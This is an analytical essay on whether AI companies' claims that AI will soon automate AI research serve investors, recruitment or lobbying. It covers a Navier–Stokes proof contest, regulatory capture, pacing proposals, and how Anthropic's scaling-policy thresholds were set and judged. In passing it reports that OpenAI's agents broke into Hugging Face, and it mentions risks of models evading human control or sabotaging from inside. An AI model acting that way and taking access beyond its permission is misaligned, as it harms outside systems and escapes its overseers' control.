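An announcement that appeals to the bank's managers because it promises savings may also make its programmers fear for their jobs. Hindustan Times describes a growing public backlash over AI's effects on prices, jobs and education, and reports that some critics dismiss warnings of job losses from Amodei and others as marketing stunts. The hostility is well documented, but it is harder to establish how much of it comes from what AI companies say rather than from higher bills or a friend's redundancy. Still, it gives the companies a reason to talk less about replacing people.

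### The race for a mathematics result

Reporters want something new, so an AI company that wants coverage has to outdo its rival's last announcement. OpenAI's June 2026 plan for automated research looks like a response to *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic had published four days earlier, but OpenAI may have been working on the plan for months. There is much better evidence of the rivalry in a contest over mathematics that September, because OpenAI admitted that a rumour about its competitor had set off the contest.

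The contest concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were working on a related problem about fluids without friction. According to a blog post by Willison (2026), also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had used Claude and OpenAI's Codex for almost a year and made a breakthrough on 15 August.

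By OpenAI's account, its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and responded by setting a new internal model to work on all those still open. After its agents solved a frictionless version of Navier–Stokes, OpenAI moved its resources to the full problem. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, found a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. When OpenAI offered a joint announcement to Buckmaster and Alpöge, the rivals the rumour was about, it learned that they had solved only their frictionless problem.

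Altman wrote of the rumour, "We were curious if ours could do it too" (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The company expected revenue of roughly $4 million an hour in 2026, so this was cheap for worldwide attention. OpenAI didn't intend to claim the prize, and said it published to report on the progress of its models. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* called such results an "unusual form of marketing" for both companies.

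The proof also made OpenAI's dates for automated research look more believable. Two days before announcing it, the company claimed to have reached its "research intern" goal. But people had chosen the problems, moved agents from one problem to another and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups, so people were still directing the research. Mathematics also suits AI agents unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, whereas an idea for training a better model may need weeks of expensive experiments, and the results may be ambiguous.

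OpenAI's victory damaged its relations with some of the people it wanted to impress. Buckmaster had published first, on 7 September. Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* reports that he said pressure from OpenAI had forced him to release the work early. He also alleged that OpenAI had twice asked him to drop Alpöge as co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck said OpenAI hadn't used the pair's prompts, models or proof.

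Buckmaster was a customer as well as a competitor, since he and Alpöge had kept their drafts in Codex. OpenAI at first said that anonymised data from their use was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, it later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts couldn't have influenced the system. Even if that is right, other scientists now have a reason to hesitate before putting unpublished work into an AI company's tools. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter criticising the industry's rush to solve problems.

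The announcements continued anyway. Lean, which appears in the table, is a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

| Date in 2026 | Announced by | Claim | Outside checks or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid | Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled"; a later study found that the Lean code and the written paper don't match |
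| 6 October | OpenAI | 722 papers in 372 groups of results | Lean versions for many, but not all |
| 26 October | OpenAI | Solutions to three more long-standing problems | OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof of one, on Yang–Mills theory |
| 20 November | Alpöge, with Claude | The Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed | Two Lean organisations certified the proof; no person had read it in full |
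| 20 November | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Navier–Stokes can break down without an outside force | A data file needed for checking was missing |

Critics worried more about what the companies left out than about false proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports mathematicians' complaint that secrecy could create an illusion of progress. The October papers were an improvement because OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems, roughly eleven for each group of results. Without that number, readers would have seen only the successes. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians that had advised OpenAI urged AI companies not to turn breakthroughs into marketing exercises. The panel also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private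 models, but OpenAI refused.

The timing of some later announcements looks suspicious. OpenAI announced its three solutions on 26 October, the day Anthropic published its S-1, but there is no evidence that it chose the day for that reason. Alpöge announced his Riemann proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and the cynical explanation false, according to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*.

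The dates support him. He made the discovery late on Sunday 15 November and messaged Amodei to ask whether he could announce it, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. Anthropic set its share price that Wednesday, so an announcement meant to raise the price should have come before then. It came on Friday, after Anthropic had sold the shares.

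## What do companies gain and lose in Washington by saying that automation is near?

AI companies have used near dates to support two kinds of requests to the US government. Some requests are for the government to let them build faster, buy their products and hold back their foreign rivals, because, they argue, the United States is in a race with China that will soon be decided. Others are for it to regulate the companies that build dangerous systems, because, they say, those systems will arrive before the government is ready. An established company can gain from such regulation if newcomers find the rules harder to comply with.

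### The race with China

The race argument depends on a deadline. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that a new power line can take ten years or more to complete. Officials can approve the line in the usual way if powerful AI is twenty years away, but if it is four years away, the line would come too late, and a slow permit starts to look like a threat to national security.

In early 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for advice on a national AI plan, and both OpenAI and Anthropic replied that March. Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, opened by saying that American companies were approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He gave China's deadline but no date for AGI, so OpenAI could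 press for urgency without risking a missed prediction.

He then asked for a great deal:

- Companies that volunteered for federal testing should get protection from state rules on the security of advanced models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year.
- The government should defend AI companies' right to train on copyrighted works. If Chinese developers could use such data and American ones couldn't, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".
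- Export rules should keep advanced chips from China, but stop capping how much computing power friendly countries can buy.
- Agencies should approve power lines and data centres faster, and cut the 12 to 18 months they take to clear AI software for government use.

Lehane told Axios, in *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), that state laws treat AI like social media, whereas OpenAI thinks it is more like electricity. He also supported government guarantees and loans for AI infrastructure, which he said the administration had already proposed. That support is hard to reconcile with Altman's position in the "backstop" dispute eight months later, although Lehane's comments covered the whole industry, particularly newcomers.

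Nearly all of these measures would help OpenAI whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2040. The near date gives officials a reason to hurry and to accept drawbacks, such as losses to copyright holders, that they might otherwise reject.

Anthropic (2025) told the same office that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It defined "powerful AI" as a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks, and its work would presumably include AI research. Anthropic expected training a single leading model to take five gigawatts of power by 2027, so it proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts for the AI industry by that year. It also wanted federal agencies to find every task in which staff process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to it.

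Anthropic used the same forecast to argue for caution. It asked the government to keep its AI Safety Institute and build up the capacity to test models for national security risks. It also wanted tighter export controls on chips, including the H20, which was designed for sale to China. The newsletter Transformer, in *What AI companies want from Trump*, judged that none of Anthropic's safety requests was particularly stringent. Anthropic thought the government should eventually require companies to test their models, but only if evidence of critical risks emerged.

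In a public post about its submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, but in the submission itself it used "could" for those dates. "Could" fits even a small probability, while "expect" suggests a chance of more than half. Transformer quoted the stronger version. The submission also stated flatly that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Still, if Anthropic had been exaggerating specifically to win over officials, the bolder wording about 2026 and 2027 should have appeared in the submission. Loose summarising explains the difference at least as well as lobbying does.

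The companies did best where the government already agreed with them, so there is little sign that their forecasts changed anyone's mind. When the administration published its plan, Anthropic noted that many of the recommendations matched its submission, and it praised the faster permits and wider federal use of AI. But the administration already wanted more energy production, as Anthropic had acknowledged in March. Anthropic's request on export controls was less welcome, and Anthropic still wanted stricter rules than the plan offered.

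Lehane (2025) sent the same office another letter on 27 October 2025, the day before OpenAI announced its target of March 2028. The letter began with America's lead in AI. The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI chose the date with officials in mind, because a company with so much business in Washington will often send letters there around the time of an announcement.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

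Economists have a well-known explanation for why companies sometimes welcome regulation. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) recounts how Bruce Yandle joined a federal agency in 1976 to review proposed rules. He expected industry to want fewer of them, but some industry representatives were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of costly ones. He compared them to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they get the bars' customers.

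In AI, the Baptists are the people who fear the technology, and the bootleggers are established companies that want fewer competitors. If a law required tests and audits that cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.07% of its revenue on them, based on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A newcomer with $100 million of revenue would spend half of it. If the law exempted small companies, most of Anthropic's advantage would disappear, because large competitors such as Google and Meta could afford the tests and audits as easily as Anthropic could.

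According to Daily Sabah, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, called Anthropic's warnings "fear-mongering" and accused the company of pushing for regulation with the hidden goal of sidelining competitors. The French AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued much the same. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. A near date would help such a plan, because a Congress that expected dangerous systems in twenty years could wait to regulate, which would give newcomers time to grow first.

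Yandle's theory explains why a law attracts support, but it doesn't settle whether the law is justified, since the Baptists may be right about alcohol. The theory is harder to apply to AI than to Sunday closing because the same company can be both bootlegger and Baptist. Amodei may sincerely fear what his models will do and also benefit from a law that slows his competitors. The two motives are therefore easier to separate when the rules that would improve safety differ from those that would help the company.

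### From racing to pacing

By 2026 the companies were more often arguing for restraint on the grounds that automation was near. Early in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei pointed out that in four years AI had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compared government to Treebeard, the wise but very slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. This part of his case for new policy relied on what AI could already do rather than on a forecast. In the same month, OpenAI suggested an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary". It had been asking for something similar since 2023, so the idea did not come from its planned share sale, though the sale might be why OpenAI repeated it that week.

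In late July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control it. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

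In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi emphasised that the open letter's signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. In *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, The Decoder reported that the signatories included Amodei, Clark and Pachocki, and that they disagreed about what should happen next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking.

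The number of signatures makes it less likely that a few executives invented the claim that automation is near for investors or officials. But "could be close" fits a wide range of dates, and most people risked little by signing. An Anthropic employee, for example, was publicly agreeing with her own chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, while Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

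OpenAI went further on 9 September, when it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. In March 2025 it had wanted federal testing to be voluntary. Between those dates, its own agents broke into Hugging Face, which was a good reason to reconsider. A single national law could also be more convenient for OpenAI than the many state laws Lehane had complained about, so the change doesn't clearly go against its interests.

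Three days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved in ways that more capable ones could make catastrophic. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this alone.
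2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman promised to match the first step. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (Outlook India) reported that he also thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back capabilities would cost a company some sales but leave it free to automate its research.

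Companies that had stressed the race with China now had to explain why slowing down wouldn't lose it. In March 2025, Lehane had told the White House that America's lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing". If OpenAI still believed that, its support for pacing meant accepting a serious risk of losing the lead. Amodei's position was more consistent. He had asked for chip controls in 2025 and, according to The Indian Express in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that American companies could slow down and stay ahead.

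This combination also holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to curb China's AI with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Sacks's accusation is similar, but with American start-ups as the victims.

### Would a shared slowdown pay?

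Steven Vaughan-Nichols, a technology journalist, suspects that AI companies have commercial reasons to want a slowdown. He suggests that a slowdown could help OpenAI "save cash on R&D" and stop weaker American rivals from catching up (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*).

Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on who has to slow down. Suppose a follower is one year behind. If only the leaders halve their pace for a year, they make six months of normal progress while the follower makes twelve, and their lead shrinks to six months. If everybody halves their pace indefinitely, the follower still has a year of normal progress to make up but needs two years to do it. A rule that limits every company's rate of improvement would entrench the leaders, while a ceiling on model capability would help the followers. Amodei wrote that coordinated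 pacing would give leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the second step of his plan look more like the kind of rule Vaughan-Nichols describes, though Amodei didn't specify a formula.

The savings from a slowdown are probably small. If Anthropic cut its internal use of computing by a quarter from the level of early 2026, it would free about $3 billion a year. But it has already contracted for the computing, so it would have to earn that money by using the computing to serve more customers. Even if only a tenth of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value depended on the next generation of systems, postponing those profits by a year would cost more than the slowdown saved, about $13 billion at Damodaran's discount rate. Saving money is a good motive for a slowdown only if a company doubts that its next models will pay for themselves, which is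 what Judge suspects.

When competitors agree to limit their own progress, each is tempted to cheat while the others comply, as in a cartel. Companies that sincerely feared an accident would face the same temptation, so a company's request for government enforcement doesn't show whether it fears an accident or wants to restrain competition. Letting outside evaluators see its training runs is better evidence of its motives, because it makes cheating harder. Anthropic offered this before any rival had agreed to do the same.

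The offer has turned out weaker than it first sounded. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the idea but writes that AI companies haven't given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Which rules would hurt the companies that support them?

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a proposed federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and measures to pace the most advanced models. Amodei's positions on state laws and liability differ sharply from what OpenAI requested in March 2025.

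| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Who would bear most of the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law overriding state AI safety laws | Opposed to broad versions | Requested for companies that volunteer for testing, March 2025 | The public, if state rules are useful; AI companies would save money |
| Protection from liability | Opposed | Requested in the same bargain, March 2025 | People whom AI systems harm |
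| Tighter chip controls on China | Requested in 2025 and 2026 | Supported for China, with fewer limits for friendly countries | Chip makers and Chinese AI developers |
| Controls on exporting trained models | Requested for "certain" models | Only if they also help American models compete | Developers that publish their models |
| Evaluators inside companies | Volunteered, and wants a law | Volunteered after Anthropic | Companies that haven't volunteered |
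| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Proposed, November 2026 | Supports pacing, without this specific rule | The companies closest to automating research |

Chip controls fit the capture theory best. They hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and reduce chip makers' sales, and they might make chips easier for American companies to buy. Controls on exporting trained models would burden Anthropic, which sells access to its models, much less than companies that publish theirs.

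Self-interest can also explain Anthropic's long-standing support for transparency laws, though slightly less easily. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amodei called such laws "the right place to start" in a January 2026 essay. They require little extra work from a company that already publishes long reports on its models. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it takes more seriously, which suggests that these laws aren't very demanding.

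Amodei's positions on state laws and liability count against the capture theory. A company that wanted rules only to burden newcomers should prefer a single federal law that it had helped to write, and should want compliance with that law to protect it in court. Amodei thought states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that following the law shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. Anthropic has more to lose in court than almost any newcomer, because it has more customers and more money for a plaintiff to pursue. OpenAI's requests in 2025 are much easier to explain by self-interest, but they are the opposite of capture through heavy regulation, because OpenAI wanted fewer rules for itself and would have extended the same relief to start-ups.

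The proposed speed limit would hurt Anthropic most. Amodei is asking Congress to limit AI that builds AI, which is at the centre of the company's business plan if thezvi's reading of the S-1 is right. This is good evidence that he takes the danger seriously, but it is weakened by the fact that he wants to prevent only "full" recursive self-improvement, so an AI that led most of the research under human supervision might still be legal. It is also weaker because Anthropic risks little by making the proposal while nobody is likely to act on it, as with its earlier offer to pause.

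### What have the warnings cost?

Anthropic's most expensive quarrel with the Trump administration was over military use of its models, not its warnings. That weakens the defence that the company's bad relations with the administration prove its warnings aren't a way to win favours. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that can deter other customers too.

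Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and in August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The finding of retaliation suggests that officials objected to Anthropic's statements as well as its refusals. But the dispute was about military uses. Officials were not punishing Anthropic for forecasting that AI would soon automate research, and the company could have ended the dispute without changing its forecasts.

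The quarrel is therefore some evidence about Anthropic's character but almost none about its forecasts. A company that gives up government sales to keep a promise about weapons is somewhat less likely to invent a date for profit. The race argument also did little to protect Anthropic. In March 2025 the company urged the government to put AI into every office, and within a year the president ordered those offices to stop using Claude.

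Sacks's "fear-mongering" charge comes closer to a penalty for the warnings themselves, and Daily Sabah reports that it spread widely within the administration. Losing the goodwill of the people who write AI policy hurts a company, and a company seeking regulatory capture would try hard to avoid it. But Anthropic was also fighting the administration's allies over state laws, so we can't tell how much of the hostility came from its forecasts.

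Trump rejected a slowdown in September. According to Alberto, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins", the same race argument that AI companies had been making to his officials the year before. If Amodei's essay was an attempt at regulatory capture, it failed, though its failure doesn't show that it wasn't one. Because Trump refused, Anthropic also lost little by calling for limits.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable. Amodei welcomed it as support for steps like his own but then still asked for a law, which a company that wanted only a reputation for caution would not have needed to do.

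A company that cares mainly about permits and contracts should name a date near enough to hurry officials but too vague to frighten them. OpenAI's 2025 submission did this, describing AGI as approaching without giving a year and warning that China aimed to overtake the United States by 2030. Anthropic gave officials a year and a list of dangers. If it was seeking political advantage, it chose its words badly for this administration, although a later one might be more receptive.

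## When does it pay a company to say less than it believes?

A near date appeals to investors and recruits, but companies also have reasons to name a later one, describe the same progress more mildly, or keep quiet. Workers who expect an automated coder next year may demand laws against it, and residents may fight the data centre that would run it. Rivals who learn that a method works will try to copy it. A company's own safety policy may require expensive precautions once AI does enough of the company's research. One of OpenAI's largest contracts also used to include terms that would change if OpenAI declared success.

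### Calming the public

A company that fears public alarm can keep its date and play down the consequences. This is safer than giving a false date because claims about consequences are harder to prove wrong. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, for example, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", expected systems that could work out new insights in 2026, and described AI's help with AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He made these claims boldly but reassured readers about daily life. He expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes, and to find new things to do as old jobs disappeared.

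In early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Ten years of experience may have changed his mind, but by 2025 he also had hundreds of millions of users to keep happy.

In May 2025 Amodei accused the industry of this kind of softening. He told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that AI companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" it. He is well placed to know what other executives say in private, but he named nobody whose public forecast differed from their private one. His own warning also shows that fear of a backlash doesn't stop every executive from speaking publicly.

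Saying less than it believes can also help a company delay regulation. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, its law on advanced AI, in June 2025, but the law doesn't take effect until January 2027. A company that keeps legislators unworried for a year before they pass such a law may gain another year without rules. This motive is strongest for a company that expects the rules to hurt it more than they hurt its competitors.

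### Keeping rivals in the dark

The Navier–Stokes contest shows why an AI company might hide a success, since a rumour of one was enough to set OpenAI to work. If a company announced that its AI had doubled the speed of its research, rivals would learn that this was possible and might devote more of their own processors to achieving it.

Anthropic gave METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, 11 weeks with its internal data and staff. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic disclosed this speed-up but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

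ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces two reasons that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave for the redactions. He said the material was commercially sensitive, and that it might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the dangers worse. Profit and safety are both reasons to make the same redactions, so we can't tell from the redactions which mattered more.

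The redactions make it much harder to forecast a date. A doubled pace today leads to an automated AI researcher soon only if it lasts. METR saw no significant bottleneck to a further increase, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Thresholds for automated research

Capability thresholds create a more specific reason for understatement. A company that has promised to take stronger precautions when its AI reaches a certain level has a reason to find that the AI hasn't reached that level.

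Businesses outside AI also respond to thresholds that trigger extra duties. French firms face many extra legal duties once they have 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms with just under 50. An employer can avoid those duties only by hiring fewer people or miscounting them. An AI company can also choose how to measure its AI and, if the threshold is in its own policy, rewrite the threshold.

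Anthropic sets its threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, with the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for AI research | None | "High": AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 |
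| Upper threshold | AI could replace all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI roughly doubles the pace of progress | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
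| What follows | Outside review if the public risk report is heavily redacted; a delay only in certain circumstances | High: stronger security. Critical: OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Under its framework, OpenAI has a stronger reason to find the upper threshold unmet, because meeting it triggers a halt. Even an honest finding that it had been met would come late, since the definition requires a fivefold speed-up to last for months. The lower threshold, High, could make OpenAI's publicity awkward. An "automated research intern" that does several days of a skilled researcher's work sounds a lot like the assistant in the definition of High, so the claim that impresses investors also invites questions about safeguards.

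Anthropic's phrase "double the rate of progress" means two years of progress in one, measured by what the models can do. If computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times as effective in a year (9 × 9), not 18. This is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much research work may produce much less than twice the progress.

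Anthropic has clarified or changed this threshold twice since February 2026. The first version of the new policy could be read as referring to productivity, but Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using its best internal model later estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Such self-reports are probably far too high, but under the productivity reading, Anthropic would have found it very hard to deny crossing the threshold.

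The July change raised the threshold more clearly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared the pace of progress only with the pace expected without AI's help. Version 3.4 also compares it with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 15 points a year. Other sources of progress then weaken, so the index would rise by only 8 points without AI but rises by 16 with it. AI has doubled the pace, which could meet the April definition. The July definition also requires a rise of 30 points, double the earlier pace, so the company falls well short.

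Anthropic gave a reasonable explanation in the policy's changelog. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which AI that merely offsets a slowdown elsewhere might never cause. But the change made the threshold harder to reach while Anthropic was approaching it. Anthropic disclosed the change in both the changelog and its August 2026 *Risk Report*.

### A weaker promise to pause

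Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The 2025 edition also had a lower threshold, which AI would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

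Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also dropped the entry-level threshold, though a separate threshold for AI that could sabotage a company from inside covers much of the same danger.

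Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own precautions are worse. Otherwise Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing, but hasn't promised to.

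At the research threshold, Anthropic also commits to ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development and tests of its models' behaviour. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these commitments come from a public list of goals, which Anthropic can revise. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April, so crossing the threshold wouldn't add their full cost.

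thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. That is a fair account of the small print. But a promise that a company can withdraw shortly before it becomes expensive is a poor costly signal, whatever the small print allowed.

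The weaker promise may have made Anthropic more candid. If admitting that it had crossed the threshold automatically delayed its next models, the admission could cost it billions of dollars. Without an automatic delay, the admission costs much less. Safety advocates who want both a firm commitment to pause and an honest measurement therefore need someone other than the company to measure.

The new policy instead tempts Anthropic to decide that a competitor is close, which would let it avoid a delay because the first promise applies only when Anthropic is clearly ahead. An outsider would find that judgement even harder to check than a measurement of Anthropic's own models.

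### The finding on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic found in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 hadn't crossed the research threshold. In August, it reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety and capability report that accompanies a model), Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in that card.

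Findings like this depend heavily on judgement. Anthropic measures progress with its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. It has to decide which past period to compare with, how many recent models make up a trend, and whether the trend will last. The hardest step is estimating how fast it would have progressed without AI, because nobody can observe that. The policy leaves the final decision to the Responsible Scaling Officer and Amodei, who owns billions of dollars of Anthropic's shares.

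METR later estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It estimated that progress overall was about 2 times as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is *r*, those figures imply that the pace without AI would be 1 + 0.2(*r* − 1). AI has therefore multiplied the pace by

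$$\frac{r}{1 + 0.2(r - 1)}.$$

At *r* = 1.9 this is about 1.6, short of a doubling. It reaches 2 when *r* is about 2.7, which is within METR's range. An honest assessor could therefore have judged the threshold met or unmet that autumn, and a biased one could have picked the convenient answer without lying. The calculation also leaves out any contribution AI made to the earlier pace, so it slightly understates AI's effect.

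In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly agreed with Anthropic's August finding. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading Anthropic's November report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company appeared to have crossed it. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic determined on 10 November that it had met the threshold, on the basis that the policy also counts a doubling the company only expects.

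Outside reviewers had found a weak argument before. Anthropic's February 2026 report judged the catastrophic risk from automated research to be very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this judgment. METR (2026) then reviewed planned changes and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

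Anthropic invited these reviews before its policy required them. The policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged to be over the threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, any of whom could object. Until July, all staff with regular security clearance received it.

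### What the law requires companies to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, including the risk that a model evades human control. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's emergency services office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so the public doesn't automatically see them.

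SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The threat to a company's reputation is probably a better deterrent. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of the usual 15 days.

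The European Union can impose much larger fines, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, under which companies send regulators a safety report on each of their most capable models. The code lists automating AI research among the capabilities they should consider. But the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, so it may not apply to a model it uses only for its own research.

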